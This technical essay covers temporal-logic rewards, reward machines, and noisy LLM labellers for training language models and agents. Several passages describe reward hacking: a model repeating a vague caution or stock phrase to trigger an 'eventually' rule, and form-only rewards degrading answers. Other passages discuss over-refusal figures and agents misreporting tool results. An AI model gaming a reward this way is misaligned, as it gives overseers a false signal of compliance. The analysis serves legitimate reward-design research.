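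Training can use scores instead of truth values. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) created a pool of 100 safety rules and had a language model score responses from 0 to 1 on them. For each pair of responses, they picked five rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differed most, then preferred the response with the higher average score. The reward model trained on these preferences led the safety ranking of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, in January 2025. Graded judgements can therefore support training, but these scores apply to whole responses and don't capture the order of events.

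LTLf propositions must be true or false, but quantitative versions of temporal logic can take a score such as a warmth of 0.6 as input. In the usual version, "always" returns the lowest score on the trace and "eventually" returns the highest, which makes both sensitive to noise. Suppose every turn of a 20-turn conversation has a true warmth of 0.8, and the labeller's scores scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 0.61, assuming a normal distribution. "Always warm" would then mostly measure the labeller's largest underestimate, and longer conversations would tend to score lower.

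### Rule Based Rewards

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view of propositions is a method that OpenAI published in November 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests briefly and politely and to answer harmless ones. They computed part of the training reward from yes-or-no propositions about each response:

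1. They broke the desired behaviour down into 21 propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, and that it uses judgmental language.
2. A grader, which is another language model, answers "yes" or "no" to each relevant proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φᵢ.
3. Rules define which combinations are good. An ideal refusal of a request for criminal advice, for example, apologises, states the inability to comply and does not judge the user. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives a score for each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed, and these scores become further φᵢ.
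4. The total reward is R = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ, where R_rm comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights wᵢ on synthetic responses, so that better responses would get higher totals.

They then trained the chatbot on R with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to measure the grader's accuracy. Average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.0% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Random guessing would get 50%, so in 2024 this approach needed a large model. The largest grader's accuracy also varied between propositions.

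| Proposition about the response | Accuracy of the largest grader |
|---|---|
| Uses threatening language | 99.6% |
| States an inability to comply | 98.3% |
| Apologises in a way that acknowledges the user's feelings | 98.3% |
| Uses judgmental language | 91.2% |
| Contains a short apology | 90.9% |
| Gently encourages the user to seek help | 87.9% |
| Answers the request completely and accurately | 82.9% |

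The grader was not consistently more accurate on crisp propositions than on graded ones. It was no better at spotting a short apology than a judgmental tone, and it did better on empathetic apologies than on plain ones. It did worst where the answer depends on knowing the subject. Narrow definitions probably helped with tone, since "judgmental" here means only criticising the user's request or values. The figures somewhat overstate the grader's accuracy, because the researchers who set the definitions also supplied the correct answers and tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 responses. Outsiders might agree with the researchers' answers less often, especially about contested propositions.

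Human evaluators then compared the trained chatbot with one trained only on helpfulness data and another trained on both helpfulness data and human judgements of safety.

| Training signal | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

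F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only when both are high. Mu and colleagues emphasise the lead of 97.1 over 91.7, but most of that gap comes from needless refusals by the model trained on human feedback. That model scored below even the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training. The lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The result therefore doesn't establish that propositions work better than human judgement in general. It does show that a language model can label yes-or-no propositions in free text well enough for reinforcement learning on a model of GPT-4's size, which refutes the strong form of the claim that text has no usable propositions.

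Rule Based Rewards contain no temporal operators. The grader judges the response as a whole, which amounts to a trace with a single step, so the reward can't distinguish an apology before the refusal from one after it. Checking order would mean running the grader on successive sentences and passing the answers to an automaton. Mu and colleagues used 13 to 18 propositions per response, depending on the type of request, so a response of 20 sentences would need 260 to 360 answers instead. On a run the size of DeepSeek's, with more than five million rollouts, that comes to over a billion answers. Putting several questions into one query would take less compute, but Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify more accurately when they get one specific task at a time.

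Labeling errors also matter less in a linear sum than in an automaton. One wrong feature among twenty rarely changes how responses rank, but one wrong label can change an automaton's state and so affect every later transition. Mu and colleagues measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 1.5% of comparisons for requests the model should answer and 0.3% for requests it should firmly refuse, although the grader got 6.4% of individual propositions wrong on average. The grader had also helped select the responses for this test, so the true rates may be higher.

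### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a response obeys the rule "never make a misleading claim", G ¬m, but at each of its n steps the labeller wrongly reports a misleading claim with probability f, independently of the other steps. The response passes only if the labeller raises no false alarms, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
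| 6.4% | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The top row uses the average error rate of OpenAI's largest grader. At that rate, a compliant 20-step trace fails almost three times out of four.

"Eventually" rules fail in the opposite direction. Under F w, "the model gives the warning at some point", a single false alarm is enough to make a trace with no warning pass. For a 20-step trace, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰, which is 73% at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, 18% at 1% and 2% at 0.1%. Rules about order can fail both ways. Under ¬r W v, a false refund label before the verification makes a compliant agent fail, and a false verification label at the start makes every later refund acceptable. Labels after the first verification don't affect this rule, so its risk of error depends on the number of steps before verification, not on the length of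 the conversation.

A score that is wrong this often can still train a model, because reinforcement learning only needs compliant rollouts to score higher on average. Suppose a 20-step response contains one misleading claim, and the labeller catches such claims 93.6% of the time. The response passes only if the labeller misses that claim and raises no false alarm at the other 19 steps, so it passes with probability 0.064 × 0.936¹⁹, or about 1.8%. A compliant response of the same length passes 27% of the time. The gap is about 25 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect labeller, and a larger number of rollouts can average out the noise.

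Averaging does not remove bias, however. Because of the labeller's mistakes, a compliant response of five steps passes the "never" rule 72% of the time and one of 20 steps only 27%, so training on that rule would push the model towards short answers. The same kind of mistakes would make an "eventually" rule push it towards long ones.

These calculations treat 6.4% as a false-alarm rate, but accuracy and false alarms are different quantities. In OpenAI's results for threatening language, the smallest grader scored 2.9% and the next size up scored 97.6%. Scores like these would result if threats appeared in about 2.5% of the responses, the smallest grader nearly always answered "yes" and the next nearly always answered "no". A grader that always answers "no" raises no false alarms, but it passes every trace, including the noncompliant ones.

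When an event is rare, even an accurate labeller can also produce many false detections. Parac, Nodari and colleagues consider a grid of 108 cells, 2 of which contain a coffee machine, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not a machine is present. One visit to every cell would produce an average of 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones, so only 65% of detections would be correct. Misleading claims are presumably rare in a good model's output too, so many of the violations a labeller reports would be false.

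The assumption that errors are independent is usually wrong too. A grader that reads 20 similar sentences by the same model tends to repeat the same mistake. In the extreme case, it misfires on either all 20 steps or none, and the compliant trace passes 93.6% of the time instead of 27%. Real graders probably fall somewhere in between. Repeated mistakes fail fewer compliant traces, but they are more dangerous in training because they depend on features of the text that the model can learn to produce. If the grader mistakes "as always, be careful" for the warning about kidney disease, the model can collect the reward by writing that phrase.

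More recent labellers do better in some settings. Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models, from Qwen-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the logs of agents in three simulated environments. Accuracy was 0.98 to 0.99 in a science laboratory, 0.87 to 0.99 in a cooking game and 0.77 to 0.79 in a truck-delivery problem. They call language models highly effective labellers, which fits the first two environments better than the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely beat Qwen-7B on the delivery problem, at 0.78 against 0.77, so the difficulty may have come from how the log related to the propositions rather than from the models' ability. Even so, these labellers paired with a temporal monitor detected violations more reliably than language models that judged the logs directly. An agent's log lists separate actions, though, so these accuracies may not carry over to advice or essays.

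### Reward machines that tolerate noise

Researchers who work on reward machines have a reply to the problem of wrong labels, the same one that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used for camera images: keep a belief b, a probability for each state the machine might be in. If the labeller gives each set σ of propositions a probability P(σ), the new belief in state u after each step is

b′(u) = Σ b(q) · P(σ), summed over all pairs (q, σ) with δ(q, σ) = u.

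Parac, Nodari and colleagues base the reward on this belief. The agent earns the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state, so a doubtful label changes the reward only slightly. They tested the method in a grid world and in a world of moving balls, where the agent also had to learn the reward machine from experience. When only the sensor for the first event was noisy, the agent did about as well on most tasks as one with a hand-written machine. An older method that treated the sensor's reports as correct did much worse under noise.

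The method becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, which matters for long texts. With every sensor at 80% confidence (a reported event is real four times out of five), agents learned to visit up to three places in a fixed order. Performance dropped at four places and collapsed at five. Parac, Nodari and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free example falls exponentially with task length. A developer who writes the rule down has an easier problem, since nobody has to infer it from noisy examples. But the agents in the experiments always received a correct signal of whether an attempt had succeeded, which a noisy labeller can't provide for free text.

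Probabilities alone don't solve the problem of repeated mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot gives one cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as fresh evidence, its belief that it has found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or it doesn't. In the paper's experiments, a robot that updated its belief this way dug in the same cell repeatedly. In another task, an agent that had to clean a kitchen often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done rose by itself. Similarly, a language model trained on an "eventually" rule could repeat a vague caution until the estimated probability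 that it had given the specific warning was close to 1.

Their solution is to train a neural network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. The network can learn that the tenth dig adds nothing to the first. Agents using this network performed nearly as well as agents with perfect labels in all four test environments. In three of them, the network had learned from 2,000 episodes in which the researchers knew the correct state at every step.

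This success does not transfer directly to language models, because Li, Chen and colleagues assume that the agent receives the true reward throughout training and is uncertain only about its own progress. In training on free text, the reward itself comes from the noisy labeller, and no true reward exists to correct it. Their remedy could still inspire a better labeller. A language model could read the conversation so far and report whether, say, a refund is awaiting confirmation. That would reduce the damage from repeated mistakes, but the language model would then be doing the temporal reasoning that the automaton was supposed to do.

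### Events that label themselves

These difficulties don't arise when the propositions come from a tool log, as in AgentLTL, because false alarms are close to zero. The difficulty of finding propositions in free text therefore can't explain why developers rarely use temporal rewards for agents that work through tools.

Many useful rules combine a recorded event with something the agent says, such as "no refund before the agent has mentioned the fee". The program can check this rule by waiting for the refund to appear in the log and then asking the labeller once whether the agent has mentioned the fee anywhere in the conversation, because the answer matters only at the moment of the refund. If the labeller's false-alarm rate is 6.4%, an agent that never mentions the fee escapes 6.4% of the time. If the program instead asked about every turn at the same error rate, and the refund came after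 20 turns, the labeller would have 20 chances to wrongly report a mention, and the agent would escape 73% of the time. A question about a whole conversation is probably harder than a question about one turn, but its false-alarm rate would have to be more than eleven times higher to cancel the gain.

Tool logs record only what the tools do. A record of a successful search doesn't show whether the agent used the result or misreported it. A rule such as "correct the user's misunderstanding before giving advice" involves no tool, so there is no logged event at which the program could make a single check. A labeller has to find both the correction and the advice in the prose, and labelling errors accumulate in full.

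## Whether language tasks break down into ordered events

A temporal rule helps only where success depends on which events happen in what order. Another explanation for the rarity of temporal rewards is that most language tasks do not meet this condition, because people judge most of what language models write by its content. If so, temporal rules would not help with most language tasks, even with a perfect labeller.

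Content and order are harder to separate than this argument implies. Shuffling the sentences of a good proof leaves it proving nothing, and a shuffled essay is not much better. A temporal rule must state the right order before training, but nobody can do that here because the order depends on what the sentences mean and which claims support which.

### Four tasks and the best rule for each

For an essay, a reasonable rule is that the writer later answers every objection raised. This can be written as G(o → F a), where o is "the writer has just raised an objection" and a is "the writer has just answered one". It has the same form as the rule that every refund is later confirmed. An essay that raises an objection and then drops it breaks the rule. But a weak answer satisfies it as well as a good one, and an essay that never raises an objection satisfies it vacuously. Stricter rules about structure,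 such as "no evidence before the thesis", would penalise good essays that build up to their thesis.

A mathematical proof has a more natural ordering rule, which is to prove each result before using it. Since the results differ from proof to proof, the rule needs a variable: for every result x, ¬used(x) W proved(x). This excludes circular reasoning, because a proof of x that relies on x uses x before proving it. It also rejects a sound proof that postpones a lemma to the end, and accepts a proof with a step that doesn't follow. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof checker already tests every inference and prevents circularity, so the temporal rule adds nothing.

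With medical advice, the order of turns can matter more than the order of sentences. One useful rule is ¬d W k, where d is "the model has just recommended a drug" and k is "the user has just described their allergies and other medicines". Because k depends on the user's statement rather than the model's question, the model needn't ask someone who has already volunteered the information. The rule catches a serious fault, recommending a drug without knowing whether it is safe for this person, but it doesn't check whether the drug is the right one. Broadening the rule to all advice would do harm, since the model should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking about allergies.

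The rule ¬r W v, which forbids a refund before verification, covers the part of the refund task that is hardest to repair afterwards. Of the six possible orders of verification, refund and confirmation, only v-r-c satisfies both refund rules, and a company can state this order in advance for every customer. The rules don't test whether the customer deserved a refund, whether the amount was right or whether the money went to the person the agent had verified. But paying before verifying is a fault in itself, whatever the agent wrote, whereas a bad order in an essay is usually a symptom of confusion about the content.

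Some commercial tasks consist almost entirely of doing things in the right order. In one test from *FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business applications, a model plays a support agent that must ask a customer for 10 to 15 pieces of information in a fixed sequence, one question per turn. The benchmark includes 200 such conversations, and a program checks the results. The second claim in the argument is therefore about how common such tasks are, and testing it requires counting them.

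### How many checkable instructions concern order

Two benchmarks contain instructions that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench in response, with 300 prompts and 58 new types.

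The table below sorts the types by what they govern. "Relative order" means one part must follow another or compare with its neighbours in a set way. "Fixed position" means something must appear at the start, at the end or in the nth place. A type with several demands goes into one of these two rows if any of its demands fits there, so the count of temporal rules errs on the high side.

| What the instruction governs | IFEval types | IFBench types | Example |
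|---|---|---|---|
| Relative order | 1 | 17 | Each question is longer than the one before |
| Fixed position | 3 | 9 | The response starts with a verb |
| Counts and ratios | 11 | 14 | At least N names of people |
| Presence or absence | 3 | 7 | No commas |
| Format | 7 | 11 | The whole response is in JSON |
| Total | 25 | 58 | |

Order and position account for 16% of the instruction types in IFEval and 45% in IFBench. A few types could go in another row (a template with three labelled parts specifies both a format and an order), but this doesn't explain such a large difference between the benchmarks. Order is therefore not rare among instructions that programs can check.

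Most of the order instructions in IFBench are puzzles, however. One requires a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run through the alphabet, and another requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of their constraints from users and wrote others to cover core skills, and they concede that the constraints may seem unnatural or contrived. Very few of the order instructions resemble a rule about events. The closest requires an unquoted explanation to follow every quoted phrase, which has the form G(q → F e).

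Datasets closer to ordinary requests contain fewer requirements about order. *VerIF* (2025) built 22,000 training examples by working backwards from existing instructions and responses to the constraints that the responses met. Its constraint categories are length, keyword, format, content and style, with none for order. *ConInstruct* (2025) does have a constraint type that requires one keyword to appear before another. Sequences of instructions are uncommon too. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 of the 541 prompts in IFEval and 256 of the 300 in IFBench have only one constraint. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists IFEval as joining its instructions with "and" but never in a chain, although two other benchmarks in the same comparison do have chains.

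The counts support the claim that order plays a small part in ordinary writing requests. But none of these datasets is a representative sample of what people want from language models, and all of them cover single pieces of text more than the work of agents.

### Training on order without a temporal logic

Pyatkin and colleagues also used GRPO to train models on such instructions, combining IFEval's 25 types with 29 new ones. Sorted the same way, six of the new types fix a position and one concerns relative order (no two adjacent words may start with consecutive letters). A Python function checks whether the response follows each instruction, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results.

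An eight-billion-parameter model called Tülu also improved on unfamiliar instructions. In the IFBench group about words, where 8 of the 13 instruction types concern order or position, its accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. In the group about sentences, where all three types do, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7%. Language models can thus learn to respect order in text from a reward computed by a program, without a temporal formula. This weakens the present explanation, because developers do sometimes reward order but write the check in ordinary code.

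In the same experiment, the model's answers got worse when the reward covered only form. One prompt combined a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with a requirement to include words such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model kept repeating those words and didn't solve the problem. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge general answers, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

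Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model. A response that earned some reward V from the instruction checks received V + 1 if the reward model's score was above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered IFBench accuracy to 30%, from 44.6% with the checks alone. Training on an essay rule like G(o → F a) would probably involve a similar trade-off.

### What LTLf cannot express

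Many of the instructions above have nothing to do with order and still have an LTLf formula. "No commas" is G ¬comma, and "use the keyword at least three times" is F(k ∧ X F(k ∧ X F k)). The second formula grows with the number, so LTLf can count up to any limit fixed in advance. When the task is to use given words in a given order, the formulas are short as well. *ABS* (2025), a method that steers a finished model's output, does this for sentences that must contain words such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw" in sequence. For each neighbouring pair, a formula of the form

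(¬(second ∨ dot) U first) ∧ F second

keeps out both the second word and the full stop until the first word has appeared, and then requires the second. Whether the sentence describes a plausible scene is outside the formula.

Other rules have no LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi warn that the logic is less expressive than it may appear. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) states that LTLf is exactly as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces, which is strictly less expressive than regular expressions. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) explains that LTLf corresponds to counter-free automata, which cannot count in a repeating cycle, such as tracking whether an event has occurred an odd or even number of times.

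One IFBench instruction, "every Nth word must be in French", requires counting words modulo N. With N = 2 and one step per word, the checker has to track whether it is at an odd or an even word, and it can't infer this from the words because the odd ones may be in any language. LTLf can't express the rule, but an automaton with two states and a rejecting state can check it. De Giacomo and Vardi address this limitation with LDLf, a richer logic that includes regular expressions and requires essentially no more computation.

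Another IFBench instruction requires each sentence to have exactly two more words than the one before. Like the rule of one confirmation per refund, this is impossible for any finite automaton to check, because the checker has to store a sentence length that can grow without limit.

Comparing data from different steps is a related difficulty. Suppose the agent verifies one customer and then refunds another. The trace satisfies ¬r W v because the events occurred in the right order. To capture the mismatch, a propositional specification would need a separate pair of propositions for every customer. First-order variables like AgentLTL's solve this by allowing a single rule that no customer x may be refunded before x is verified. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses rules that combine order with such comparisons. In its retail example, an agent may cancel an order only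 if the order belongs to the user making the request.

Variables don't add arithmetic to the logic. The rule "The refunds to a customer must never exceed their payments" requires adding up amounts across the whole trace, rather than matching one event with another. Since every rollout has a maximum length, an LTLf formula for each of these rules exists in principle, but it could be enormous. This is a good reason to write such a check in Python, where it takes a few lines, but it doesn't explain the absence of formal rules like ¬r W v, which the logic can easily express.

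### Subtasks that can happen in any order

Another weakness of automata is that they can become very large when a task has many parts but no fixed order. In the *FireBench* test, checking that ten questions are asked in sequence takes 11 states, one for each number of questions asked so far, plus a rejecting state. If the agent could ask the questions in any order, the automaton would need a separate state for each possible set of questions already asked. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets, and fifteen have 32,768.

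Any automaton for this task needs a separate state for each subset of questions the agent may have already asked. Of any two different subsets, one contains a question q that the other lacks. If the agent then asks every question except q, it finishes the task in the first case but not in the second, so the automaton must have been in different states. A task whose n parts can be done in any order therefore needs up to 2ⁿ states.

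Using a separate automaton for each question avoids the problem. Ten two-state automata have 20 states in total, and they are all the trainer needs if the reward is the sum of their scores. Pyatkin and colleagues' reward and AgentLTL's compliance score are both sums of this kind. Separate automata also allow an all-or-nothing reward, which the trainer gives only if all ten accept at the end.

The large number of states does hurt some learning algorithms. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, study an agent that collects boxes on a grid and brings them to a station one at a time. The standard algorithms for reward machines learn separate estimates of how good each action is in each state of the machine, so more states mean more to learn. Levina and colleagues propose three changes:

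- A numeric reward machine counts the remaining boxes, which makes the task easy to write down. The agent can't learn from it directly, because one state then stands for many different stages of the task.
- An agenda reward machine labels each state with the set of subtasks still to do, and merges states that have the same label. Ten boxes can be collected in 3,628,800 orders, but only 1,024 different sets of boxes can remain.
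- A coupled reward machine splits these states by subtask, so that the agent learns how to reach each box separately and a higher-level controller chooses which to fetch next.

In their experiments, learning with coupled machines scaled better than existing reward-machine algorithms. GRPO doesn't need this remedy because it uses only the rollout's score and keeps no estimate for each machine state. The blow-up therefore poorly explains why language models are rarely trained with temporal rewards, though it may have discouraged people who knew reward machines from the older setting.

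### Small automata from agents' traces

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that agents' behaviour has more sequential structure than is apparent from their long transcripts. The researchers extracted finite automata from recorded runs in twelve public datasets. They reduced each message to one of a small set of activities, usually the name of the tool or action. They then created a start state and one state for each activity, and connected two states if the second activity had directly followed the first. They removed most connections that occurred only once.

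The resulting automata have 7 to 43 states. The table lists the eight datasets of real runs on which the researchers could also try to predict failure. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Agents' work | Runs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
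| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Software repair | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |

On new runs, the automata could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so the order of activities is far from arbitrary. On tau2-bench, one automaton built from the runs of four language models fitted every model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues infer that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of activities more than the choice of model does.

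The small number of states is weak evidence of structure, because the method always produces one more state than there are activities, however orderly or chaotic the runs are. The 43 states only reflect a vocabulary of 42 activities. The rejection of shuffled runs is better evidence.

A compact description of what agents do also does not provide a compact rule for doing it well. Every state of these automata is accepting, and the automata describe both failed and successful runs. How well a run fits the automaton predicts success no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The higher figures in the table come from other measurements the researchers attached to the states, such as how often a run visits each state, how long the messages are and how many errors occur. On tau2-bench, they built separate automata for successful and failed runs, and the two had identical structures. In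 AgentLTL, where the prescribed order was known, models still reached many correct answers through traces that violated that order.

This doesn't show that temporal rules are useless for such tasks, because the extracted automata track only the last activity. Suppose an agent exchanges a message with the customer between the verification and the refund. After the message, the automaton is in the same state whether or not a verification came before it, so it permits the refund in both cases. It can't express ¬r W v (no refund before a verification), which takes three states and a record of earlier activities. Someone who knows the company's policy can write that rule down, but a method that records only which activity followed which won't find it.

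In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to group an agent's actions and their results into categories, then a learning algorithm to infer a probabilistic automaton whose states can reflect earlier history. They applied this method to a security-testing agent on 12 machines and used the automata to give hints to a smaller model. Hints based on a common path did not raise the smaller model's success rate, but more adaptive hints increased it several-fold.

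Software repair seems to offer the best case for a compact rule of success. In SWE-agent, successful runs used 9 of the 25 states and 16 connections between them, while failed runs used all 25 states and 60 connections. Part of this difference must come from sample size, since 84.3% of the runs failed and a larger sample contains more rare events. The strongest single sign of success was that the agent submitted its repair. As a temporal rule, this is F submit, which an agent stuck in a loop would violate. However, an agent that submits a broken repair also satisfies the rule, and only running the code can show whether the repair works.

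## What an automaton adds when the model can read its whole history

Even where order matters and a program can check it, an automaton may offer a language model less than it offers an agent in a grid world. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines to make learning faster. They argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, the learner might as well see its structure. That structure gives a conventional learner memory, lets it reuse experience, and splits a task into subtasks. A language model already has the memory, and the reused experience is of no use in the usual way of training one. If the subtasks alone don't justify the effort, developers have had little reason to adopt reward machines.

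### Memory, replay and subtasks

An agent loses a point for issuing a refund in q0 (no verification yet) and nothing for issuing one in q1 (verified), but a conventional agent that sees only the customer's latest message can't tell the two cases apart. Toro Icarte and colleagues solve this by showing the agent a pair (s, q), where s is the situation and q is the automaton's state. Alechina and Logan note that without the automaton's state, standard algorithms often fail on even simple tasks.

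The automaton also lets the agent reuse one experience across several automaton states. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how good each action is in each pair and updates its estimates after every step. If the agent issues a refund in q1, a program can look up what the same refund would have done in the automaton's other states and add those results to the agent's experience.

| State before the refund | State after it | Reward |
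|---|---|---|
| q1 (what really happened) | q2 | 0 |
| q0 (replayed) | q3 | −1 |
| q2 (replayed) | q2 | 0 |

The agent has done nothing wrong, yet it has learned that a premature refund costs a point.

Finally, each transition between two different states can become a subtask with its own policy. For the refund agent, the subtasks are verifying (q0 to q1), refunding (q1 to q2), and confirming (q2 back to q1). The designer can leave out the transition from q0 to q3. A higher-level policy picks the next subtask, and the agent gets a bonus for completing each one, so it receives feedback long before the conversation ends.

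These gains can be large. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points. A standard algorithm given the automaton's state only as an extra input did no better than random after 30 million steps. The robot learned to complete about nine laps per episode with replay and about six with subtasks. The subtask version did worse because each policy drove the robot at full speed towards one point without preparing it to turn around. On a second task, a chain of checkpoints with a reward only at the last one, the subtask version did best.

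### The transcript as the state

A language model chooses its next action from the prompt and everything that has followed it, which *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes as the state in language-model training. If the refund agent verified the customer ten turns ago, the verification call is still in the transcript. Running the labeller and the automaton over that transcript recovers the automaton's state, so adding that state to the model's input adds no information.

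This has two exceptions. A proposition may depend on something that never appears in the model's transcript, such as a fraud flag in a database, or the software around an agent may delete or summarise old messages to save space. In either case, the automaton's state would give the model information that its transcript lacks.

Replay has no direct use in GRPO, which samples its rollouts from the current model. As *ECOD* (2026) describes, GRPO computes advantages without a learned critic, a network that estimates how good a situation is. Replayed experience would therefore have no stored estimate to correct. PPO usually trains a critic, but it also learns from recent rollouts.

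Another obstacle would remain with any algorithm, because a transcript fits only one automaton state. In a grid world, the agent can stand in the office with or without coffee, so the same situation fits several states. Replaying a refund from q0 would pair that state with a transcript that shows the verification taking place. A trainer could delete the verification and let the model continue from the edited transcript, but that would require the usual computation for a new rollout instead of reusing an old one.

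### Partial credit in a group of eight

GRPO doesn't train a separate policy for each subtask, but it can still use partial credit for completed subtasks. Suppose every customer in the training set is owed a refund, and a rollout scores 1 if the agent verifies the customer, then pays the refund, then confirms it, and 0 otherwise. To check this, the automaton needs one more state, q4, for "refund confirmed", and q1 now means "verified, no refund yet".

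If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The two passes get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six failures get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A rollout that omitted the confirmation gets the same −0.58 as one that paid a stranger. If all eight rollouts fail, they all get an advantage of zero.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common when a task is hard. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tev* that a model that succeeds with probability p fails every attempt in a group of G with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01.

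The automaton can restore a signal by paying for progress. Give each state a potential Φ that reflects how far the work has advanced: 0 for q0, 1/3 for q1, 2/3 for q2, 1 for q4 and 0 for the violation state q3. If each rollout's score is the potential of its last state, a group of eight failures might look like this:

| How the rollout ended | Rollouts | Φ | Advantage, pass or fail | Advantage, progress |
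|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification, no refund (q0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Refund before verification (q3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Verified, no refund (q1) | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Verified and refunded, not confirmed (q2) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | +2.12 |

Making all the payments ten times smaller would leave these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The new signal discourages the premature refund no more than it discourages doing nothing, so the designer needs to keep a separate penalty for violations. It also most strongly encourages the agent that left a refund unconfirmed, even though that agent broke a rule the more cautious agents obeyed. This encouragement is worthwhile only if some later rollouts go on to send the confirmation. AgentLTL's compliance score, which also rewards partly correct procedures, carries a similar risk.

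### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard way to pay for progress without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, replaces the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a positive number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. The potential has to depend on the state alone, and all terminal states must have the same potential, normally zero. To see why this works, take γ = 1 and add up the extra payments over a whole rollout. Each state's potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. Every rollout starts in the same state, so if every rollout also ends at potential zero, the extra payments add the same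 constant to every total.

For the trace v-r, the agent receives 1/3 for the verification and 1/3 for the refund, then loses 2/3 when the conversation ends. These extra rewards sum to zero, as they do for every other trace. Q-learning can still benefit from the early rewards because it updates its estimates after each step. Standard GRPO uses only the total, so shaping that meets the condition leaves its advantages unchanged, and the model still learns nothing from eight failures.

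Scoring each turn by the rewards that follow it doesn't solve the problem either. With γ = 1, those rewards add up to the remaining ordinary reward minus Φ(s), where s is the state before the turn. The action in that turn can't change Φ(s), so the potential doesn't help distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem and solving it. In their coffee example, the condition on terminal states has a result that looks odd. Breaking a decoration ends the task, so it must have the same potential as delivering the coffee, and the agent gets a shaped reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee. In their experiments, this shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in continuous environments.

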